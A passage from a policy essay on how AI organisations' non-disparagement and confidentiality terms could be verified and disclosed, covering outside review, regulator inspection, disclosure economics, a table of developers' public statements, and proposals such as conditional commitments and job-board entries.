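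American government contracting has a comparable requirement. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Representation by the offeror*, a company bidding for a federal contract must declare that it will not make staff or subcontractors sign confidentiality agreements that stop them from reporting waste, fraud or abuse to investigators. A company that doesn't can't win the contract. But under the regulation, the official awarding the contract "may rely on" the declaration unless there is reason to question it, so the government mostly takes bidders at their word. The Civilian Agency Acquisition Council and Defense Acquisition Regulations Council clarified that the declaration applies to future agreements, so a bidder can make it truthfully without revealing what its staff signed in the past.

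The SEC required more from KBR. The company agreed to make reasonable efforts to contact employees in the United States who had signed its confidentiality statement since August 2011 and tell them that they did not need permission to approach the authorities. It then had to certify in writing that it had done so, describe what it had done and attach supporting evidence, and SEC staff could ask for more. Larkfield's officer could similarly attach a description of the search to her declaration.

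The person who signs the declaration should also have to state that she made reasonable enquiries. If she vouches only for what she personally knows, she can excuse any error by saying she didn't know. Altman, for example, said he had not known how OpenAI was using its equity provisions.

It is harder to establish who could hold her liable for a false declaration. Lying to investors or to a government can bring penalties, but a false voluntary statement on a non-profit's website may give nobody grounds to sue. An organisation could fix this by writing the declaration into its contracts with staff. Staff it later asked to sign a non-disparagement term could then sue for breach of contract.

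### Inspection by a regulator

A regulator can demand documents that a company would not show an auditor it hired. Since 2015, the SEC has brought cases over agreements that impede whistleblowers, according to Davis Polk's *SEC brings whistleblower enforcement actions against seven companies*. Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the SEC’s Latest Enforcement Sweep* explains that the SEC has done so even without evidence that the wording discouraged anyone. The SEC can therefore act on an agreement's text alone.

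These investigations can be thorough. In May 2026 the shoe retailer Foot Locker agreed to pay $148,000 over separation agreements that about 148 departing employees signed between 2020 and 2024, according to *SEC Enforcement* (2026). Davis Polk reports that one of the four companies the SEC charged in 2023 was private, and that the agency first challenged a consulting agreement in 2024. Both precedents matter for AI developers, since some are private companies and many use contractors.

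Every SEC case over the disputed wording has so far ended in a settlement, so no court has decided whether that wording impedes whistleblowers (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). A company with enough money and determination might fight the SEC and win.

Routine inspection would catch more than investigations that depend on a tip. SEC examiners already read some investment advisers' and brokers' employment and severance agreements, compliance manuals and codes of ethics, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Examiners Focus on Investment Adviser and Broker-Dealer Compliance With Whistleblower Rules* (2016). But being open to inspection doesn't guarantee that anyone finds a problem quickly. D. E. Shaw was a registered investment adviser, and its exit papers still went uncorrected until 2023.

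The SEC looks for terms that restrict reports to government agencies, and KBR satisfied it by adding a sentence that allowed them. If Larkfield added the same sentence to its non-disparagement term, the term could pass an SEC inspection and still forbid all public criticism. Legislators would have to give an agency the job of checking for such bans, and pay for the inspectors.

Outsiders may not learn what a regulator finds, either. The 2024 complaint about OpenAI reached The Washington Post through a congressional source, according to Luskin.

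### The methods compared

The costs below are rough judgements, not quoted prices.

| Method | Who does the work | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing templates | The company's lawyers | Restrictive wording in standard forms | Unpublished forms, old versions, negotiated agreements | A few days |
| Public release from secrecy | The company's lawyers, then signers | Any agreement whose signer speaks | Agreements whose signers stay silent | Very low |
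| Outside review | A lawyer or auditor | Terms in the agreements it reads | Agreements missing from its list | Hours for a non-profit, weeks for a large company |
| Officer's signed statement | The officer and her staff | What a careful internal search finds | Deliberate lies and careless searches | Low, plus the officer's legal risk |
| Inspection by a regulator | Public officials | Documents the company would rather withhold | Terms that the regulator's law allows | High, and mostly public money |
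| Confidential channel | A trusted third party and signers | Side letters absent from company files | Agreements nobody sends | Moderate, for years |

An outside review and a release from secrecy work well together because each can catch what the other misses. The reviewer can find terms that signers have forgotten or prefer not to discuss, as long as the agreements are in the files. Signers can reveal agreements that the company left out. To deceive the public, Larkfield would have to hide an agreement from the reviewer and rely on everyone who signed it to stay quiet. Even a ten-person non-profit could afford both the review and the release.

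### A model declaration

Larkfield's original sentence, "We do not use non-disparagement terms," leaves room for several evasions. "Use" could refer only to new agreements, and "we" might exclude a foreign subsidiary. The declaration in the left-hand column is longer but harder to evade.

| Sentence | Loophole it closes |
|---|---|
| "No contract, policy or form that Larkfield AI or its affiliates now offer in any country forbids truthful criticism of Larkfield based on public facts." | The company renames the term, moves it to another document, or keeps it in contracts abroad. |
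| "This applies to employees, contractors, advisers and directors, and to settlements and side letters as well as templates." | The company answers only for its standard staff contracts. |
| "We permanently release everyone who ever signed such a term, and we will keep any promise we made to them in return." | Old agreements stay in force, or the company merely promises not to enforce them, or it leaves out mutual terms. |
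| "Anyone who signed may say so, publish the wording and contradict this declaration, whatever their agreement provides." | Secrecy provisions stop the people who know that the declaration is false from correcting it. |
| "A law firm named below traced our agreements from payroll and payment records, read all of them, and has published its findings without names." | The reviewer sees only the agreements that the company chose to provide. |
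| "Our chief executive signs this after reasonable enquiries, anyone it covers may enforce it, and we will announce any change before it takes effect." | Nobody is answerable for a false statement, or the company quietly brings the terms back. |

OpenAI left mutual terms out of its release. A company that does the same would have to narrow the third sentence and say that some mutual terms remain in force.

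An organisation that still wants non-disparagement terms in some settlements can't truthfully publish the table's first sentence. It could instead describe that exception, attach the wording of those terms, and release only the people the exception doesn't cover.

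## Whether disclosure changes what employers do

Even if outsiders could check every declaration, an employer might publish severe terms and go on using them. Disclosure changes what an employer does only if somebody reacts to it, for example if applicants go elsewhere or staff object. Employers also have to disclose their terms first, and few organisations have.

### Why silence might not last

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that sellers who can prove the quality of their goods will end up revealing it, even if no law requires them to. Buyers who hear nothing suspect the worst, so the better sellers speak up, and buyers then think even less of the sellers who remain silent. Economists call this process unravelling.

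Suppose five AI organisations recruit from the same pool of applicants. Organisation A has no non-disparagement terms, and the terms get harsher from B to E. E imposes a secret lifetime ban and threatens vested equity. An applicant who knew the terms would want no extra salary at A, $2,000 a year extra at B, $4,000 at C, $7,000 at D and $10,000 at E. If no organisation publishes its terms, applicants can't tell the five apart and want the average, $4,600, from each. A is then paying for terms it doesn't use, so it publishes. The average for the other four rises to $5,750, which gives B a reason to publish too.

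| Still silent | Extra salary applicants want from each | Next to publish | What it saves per hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | $4,600 | A | $4,600 |
| B, C, D, E | $5,750 | B | $3,750 |
| C, D, E | $7,000 | C | $3,000 |
| D, E | $8,500 | D | $1,500 |
| E | $10,000 | Nobody | Nothing |

By the last row, applicants can work out E's terms from its failure to disclose them, but no organisation has changed its terms yet. E now has a financial reason to do so, because it pays $10,000 more per hire than A. It will drop its term if the silence of former staff is worth less to it than that. If E has a lot to hide, it may prefer to keep paying. So even complete disclosure could leave the harshest terms in place at the employer that most fears criticism.

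### Why it hasn't happened

Unravelling requires claims that outsiders can check. Otherwise E can falsely say that it has no terms, and readers can't tell that A's statement is honest. An outside review and a release from secrecy would let outsiders check such claims, but readers still have to take most of the developers' statements on trust.

An organisation will also publish its terms only if doing so costs less than it saves. Putting a template online costs little, but an organisation that publishes may attract blame that silent ones escape. If that blame costs each organisation the equivalent of $2,000 per hire, A, B and C still publish. D would save only $1,500, so it keeps its terms hidden, as does E, and theirs are the two harshest sets.

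People also have to notice who hasn't disclosed. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in a laboratory experiment, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a secret number and chose whether to reveal it, and another player guessed it. The first player earned more when the guess was higher. Players mostly revealed high numbers and hid low ones, as the theory predicts, but many guessers weren't suspicious enough when a number was hidden unless they got repeated feedback. Similarly, if half the applicants in the example have never heard of non-disparagement terms, that half will ask silent employers for nothing extra. After A and B publish, C will stay silent because it faces an average demand of $3,500, compared with $4,000 if it published.

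Finally, an organisation can't disclose its terms unless it knows what they are. The British government departments that couldn't tell auditors how many exit agreements they had signed could not have published a count. A company with contracts in a dozen countries may have disclosed nothing because nobody there has checked what the contracts say.

OpenAI, whose terms were the harshest of the three developers', made the first large concession, and only after a journalist had published them. If unravelling were under way among AI organisations, those with the mildest terms would have disclosed first. Organisations that have never used such terms could easily say so, but statements to that effect are hard to find. They may see no point in making them, because applicants rarely ask.

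### What organisations have declared

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked companies whether their employment, separation or settlement agreements contained non-disparagement or confidentiality clauses that could deter people from disclosing safety concerns. This is the closest thing to a common questionnaire. The institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) includes answers from five companies. The table combines them with the developers' other statements up to early November 2026. The layout of the published answers makes it somewhat unclear which company gave which answer, so entries marked "apparently" are the most likely reading.

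| Organisation | What it has said | Date | Past agreements | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Released former staff and promised to drop the term from exit papers | May 2024 | Covered | Mutual terms |
| OpenAI | Survey: no non-disparagement clauses in its agreements | Late 2025 | Not addressed separately | Mutual terms; confidentiality clauses may limit public disclosure |
| Anthropic | Was removing the term from standard agreements; signers may say they signed | Summer 2024 | Secrecy waived; no enforcement against safety concerns | Criticism on other subjects; its own obligations to signers |
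| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy: no term will stop people raising safety concerns | October 2024, kept in July 2026 | No general release | Criticism on other subjects |
| Google DeepMind | Survey, apparently: clauses limit only public disclosure | Late 2025 | Not addressed separately | Internal reports and reports to regulators |
| Google DeepMind | Ended the term at departure for new hires; will not enforce it against former staff | October and November 2026 | Only a promise not to enforce | Current staff; new hires while employed |
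| xAI | Survey: apparently left this question blank | Late 2025 | – | – |
| Z.ai | Survey: declined the whistleblowing questions | Late 2025 | – | – |
| Meta | No public statement found outside the 2026 survey | – | – | – |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral | No public statement found | – | – | – |
| METR, Redwood Research, Future of Life Institute, AI Whistleblower Initiative | No public statement found | – | – | – |

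The last row covers four non-profits that evaluate AI companies, study AI safety or campaign for openness. The lack of a statement from them is not evidence that they use non-disparagement terms. But the Institute's survey goes only to companies, so nobody has asked the non-profits as a group the same question.

OpenAI's survey answer is the clearest declaration by any developer in the table. In it, the company repeats the exception for mutual terms that it made in May 2024. After a year and a half of occasional questions, it still does not say how many people the exception covers.

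In October 2024 Anthropic added its promise on non-disparagement to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's public framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still includes it. The company promises not to impose non-disparagement obligations on employees, candidates or former employees in a way that could discourage them from publicly raising safety concerns. Any non-disparagement clause it does offer must let the signer raise those concerns and disclose that the clause exists.

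Anthropic's policy limits what the company may put in a non-disparagement term, but readers can't learn from it whether Anthropic still uses one. A signer may reveal that the clause exists, but the policy doesn't explicitly allow her to publish the wording. It also doesn't release people who signed earlier agreements. As with any safety exception, signers must judge which criticism it covers.

Anthropic left the promise in place when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, in a year when it gave up larger ones. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists Anthropic among four companies that had weakened or voided pledges to pause development unilaterally. Keeping a promise about contract wording is much easier than pausing, so the promise's survival is only modest evidence of how firmly Anthropic would hold to it under pressure. The chief executive and the officer responsible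 for the policy can propose a change, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest. Anthropic need not publish the change until the day it takes effect.

The survey also made answers hard to compare by asking about non-disparagement and confidentiality in a single question. OpenAI answered yes because of its confidentiality clauses, but said it didn't use non-disparagement clauses outside mutual agreements. Anthropic apparently answered no, although it presumably has confidentiality terms, as almost every technology company does. A reader who compared only the yes-or-no answers would think OpenAI's contracts were much more restrictive than Anthropic's, which the answers don't establish.

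Google DeepMind's apparent answer was misleading as well as unclear. It seems to have chosen an option that describes reports inside the company and to regulators as "explicitly unrestricted", but Kirsch later said that the lifetime clause he signed in 2024 made no exception for protected disclosures. Google may have written the exception into another document, such as a code of conduct, but a person reading their own agreement wouldn't have found it. Asking two or three separate questions and requesting the wording of the terms would have been far more useful.

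### Indexes and campaigns

The Institute's index meets one condition of the unravelling argument by showing which companies answered its survey and which stayed silent. In December 2025 the Institute's president, Max Tegmark, told Fortune (2025) that companies had begun to take the index more seriously, and gave Google's openness about its whistleblower policy as an example. He has an obvious interest in saying so. Meta was then the only one of the five American companies that hadn't responded. By the summer of 2026 Meta had answered, but xAI, which took part in 2025, was missing from the list of respondents.

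Non-disparagement terms make little difference to the grades, however, so a company that wants a higher rank would gain more by improving other things. The 2026 index has 37 indicators, three of them about whistleblowing. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), an explicit exception to such terms for safety reports is only one of many criteria within one indicator. The 2026 index criticises Meta for "active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement", yet Meta rose from sixth place to fourth overall.

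The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports people who report problems at AI companies, has run a narrower campaign. In July 2025 it called on developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, the rules for reporting a concern and for protecting people who do. Among frontier companies, only OpenAI had done so, and only after the revelations about its exit papers (AI Whistleblower Initiative, 2025). The campaign argued that companies lose nothing by publishing these policies because they contain no trade secrets. A template separation agreement contains no trade secrets either, so the same argument applies to it.

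Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one company responded to the group's request with a cease-and-desist letter. Other companies became more open. OpenAI published a longer policy in January 2026. The Information described this as following similar steps by Anthropic. The campaigners had evaluated the 2024 version with outside experts and given OpenAI's leadership their findings. AI Whistleblower Initiative's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the new policy the most comprehensive among frontier companies.

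OpenAI disclosed in its 2025 survey answers that it had no timetable for dealing with reports. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) seems to address that gap for reports of misconduct. The company aims to acknowledge these within two business days and normally to give an update within 30. The policy sets no such times for safety concerns that involve no misconduct.

The campaign may have influenced OpenAI's policy, but so may California's SB 53, which took effect eleven days before the date on the policy. The Act requires large developers to give monthly updates to employees who report certain dangers anonymously, and OpenAI's policy mentions it. Outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI would have changed in response to a survey and criticism alone.

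OpenAI's policy does little for someone bound by a non-disparagement term. Its main text doesn't mention these terms. It lets people report to outside authorities, but the terms mostly matter when someone wants to speak publicly. Its definition of personnel covers employees, interns and contractors but not former employees, who are mentioned only in the section for the European Union. OpenAI could publish and improve the policy without changing its separation agreements.

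### Change after exposure and change after disclosure

Companies have made their largest known concessions on non-disparagement terms after exposure in the press. OpenAI and Google both made concessions within ten days of the first reports. Anthropic began removing its terms soon after OpenAI's concessions and before anyone had publicly accused it, so exposure at one company may have prompted another to act.

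Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, offers an explanation in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*. He argues that AI companies fear their staff will conclude they are working for the bad guys, which will make it harder to keep and hire the people they need. Many people inside the companies also want to do the right thing. This fits the cases of OpenAI and Google, where current staff were among those objecting. But the argument rests on examples, and people who collect examples of successful pressure tend to overlook the failures.

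Meta is a counterexample. In March 2025 it won an arbitrator's order that stopped Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her memoir about the company, because she had signed a non-disparagement term when she left. The order drew a great deal of publicity to the term and the book, but Meta kept relying on the agreement. A company that has decided to fight a critic publicly may have little reputation left to protect on that subject.

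Voluntary disclosure has a weaker record. If the survey answer was Google DeepMind's, the company had stated in late 2025 that its agreements limited public disclosure, but it made no reported change until the press covered the clause almost a year later. After saying that Wave used the terms, Quirk wrote in a forum thread that the discussion was making him consider whether to change them, but this doesn't show that Wave changed them.

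The comparison is biased against disclosure in one respect. Journalists look for the harshest terms, which leave the most room for improvement, whereas a company that plans to disclose its terms may improve its contracts first so that the disclosure reflects well on it. The improvement then comes before the disclosure and looks unconnected with it. Anthropic's 2024 promise may be an example, because the company had started removing the terms months before it wrote the promise into its policy. To detect the effect, a researcher would need dated contract templates from before and after a company decided to publish.

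### What pay-transparency laws did

Laws that force employers to reveal what they pay have produced much better evidence, because they apply to only some firms. From 2006 Denmark required firms with at least 35 employees to give staff wage statistics broken down by sex. Morten Bennedsen, Elena Simintzi and colleagues compared firms above and below that size in *Do Firms Respond to Gender Pay Gap Transparency?* (2022). The gap between men's and women's pay fell by two percentage points, or 13% of its earlier level, mainly because men's pay grew more slowly.

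Britain went further and made employers with at least 250 staff publish their gender pay gap figures. Jack Blundell, Emma Duchini and colleagues made a similar comparison in *Pay Transparency and Gender Equality* and found that the law closed about 19% of the gap, again through slower growth in men's pay. Employers under more public scrutiny seemed to narrow their gaps the most. In Austria, by contrast, firms only had to produce an internal report, and employees who passed it to outsiders could be fined. Andreas Gulyas, Sebastian Seitz and Sourav Sinha found no measurable effect on pay there in *Does Pay Transparency Affect the Gender Wage Gap?* (2023).

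Denmark's statistics also went to staff and not to the public, and its gap still narrowed, so the evidence doesn't show that disclosure works only when it is public. It is safer to conclude that forced disclosure can change employers' behaviour modestly, and that its design matters in ways researchers don't yet fully understand. For AI organisations, the Austrian result is at least a reason to doubt that showing terms to staff under a duty of secrecy would achieve much.

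Many American states have passed laws giving private-sector workers the right to tell each other what they earn, which resembles a waiver of secrecy more than a declaration. Zoë Cullen and Bobak Pakzad-Hurson, in *Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency* (2023), found that wages fell by about 2% after these laws took effect. They argue that employers bargain harder when they know everyone else will hear about a raise and ask for the same.

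Something similar could happen with separation agreements. A determined leaver can sometimes get the non-disparagement clause removed, and one former Wave employee got hers changed. If everyone could see who had won an exception, a company might refuse them all. Everyone would then face the same strict term, and well-advised leavers would be worse off than before. Or the company might decide that a clause it has to delete for everyone isn't worth having. The evidence from the pay laws doesn't show which is more likely.

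The analogy is weak in other ways too. Readers can rank employers by pay gap more easily than by contract terms, which they have to interpret. An underpaid woman can use published figures to demand a raise or bring a discrimination claim, but reading her employer's non-disparagement term usually gives her no legal claim. Much of the benefit of free criticism also goes to the public, who aren't present when the company and the departing employee bargain. And because the pay laws were compulsory, their effects are weak evidence about voluntary disclosure, which the organisations with the worst terms are the most likely to decline.

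### Starting a norm

If organisations stay silent because they fear being blamed alone, they could make a conditional commitment, in which each promises to publish once enough of the others are ready. In the example of the five organisations, suppose that publishing alone costs $5,000 per hire in criticism, but only $500 once at least three have published, because critics no longer have a single target. Nobody publishes alone, since even A would save only $4,600. If A, B and C publish on the same day, all three end up better off than when everyone was silent. D would then save $1,500 at a cost of $500, so it publishes as well.

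A trusted third party could collect the declarations confidentially and release them once it has three. The threshold should be well below full participation, because otherwise E can block the arrangement by doing nothing.

AI developers already make promises that depend on their competitors' actions, and on harder subjects. In an appendix to its policy, Anthropic promises to match its competitors' precautions if it has strong evidence that all those with comparably powerful models have contained the risk of catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute complains that companies' offers to pause development depend on many rivals stopping together, with nobody moving first and no agreed trigger. A declaration about contracts is much easier to arrange, because anyone can check whether a company has published one. Developers also have less reason to wait for rivals before abolishing the terms than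 before pausing. A company that stops training models may fall behind, but one that deletes a clause from its severance template loses very little to its rivals, so it would need to explain why it would release its former staff only if they did the same.

Funders could push non-profits to disclose their terms, since many non-profits depend on a few large donors. A donor could ask every grant applicant to attach its template agreements and say whether anything its staff sign forbids truthful criticism. Asking all applicants would avoid singling any out. The donor would need to see the templates because a yes-or-no answer would hide how much the terms differ, and some applicants would answer "no" without checking. Donors have much less influence over the large developers, which get their money from investors and customers.

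Job boards carry listings from both AI developers and AI safety organisations. 80,000 Hours runs one that many people use to look for work on AI safety. A board could add a line to each listing that gives the employer's non-disparagement term, states that it has none, or reads "no answer". The "no answer" entry would matter most, because it would show applicants who had never heard of these terms that they could ask about them. An employer that disliked the entry could replace it by sending the board a short reply. The board would have to include the line for every employer, even those whose listings it most wants to keep.

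Applicants can also ask employers about these terms, and they have the most influence between receiving an offer and accepting it. But their questions may not reach anyone beyond the person who answers them. The former Wave employee who negotiated her agreement thought it plausible that the person she dealt with could change an individual agreement but not the template. Several people might have objected without the founders hearing of it. An employer can make a private exception for each candidate who objects and leave the default terms unchanged.

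Candidates would do better to ask for the template in writing and ask whether it is public. A recruiter who has already sent the same document to thirty people has little reason to keep it off the website.
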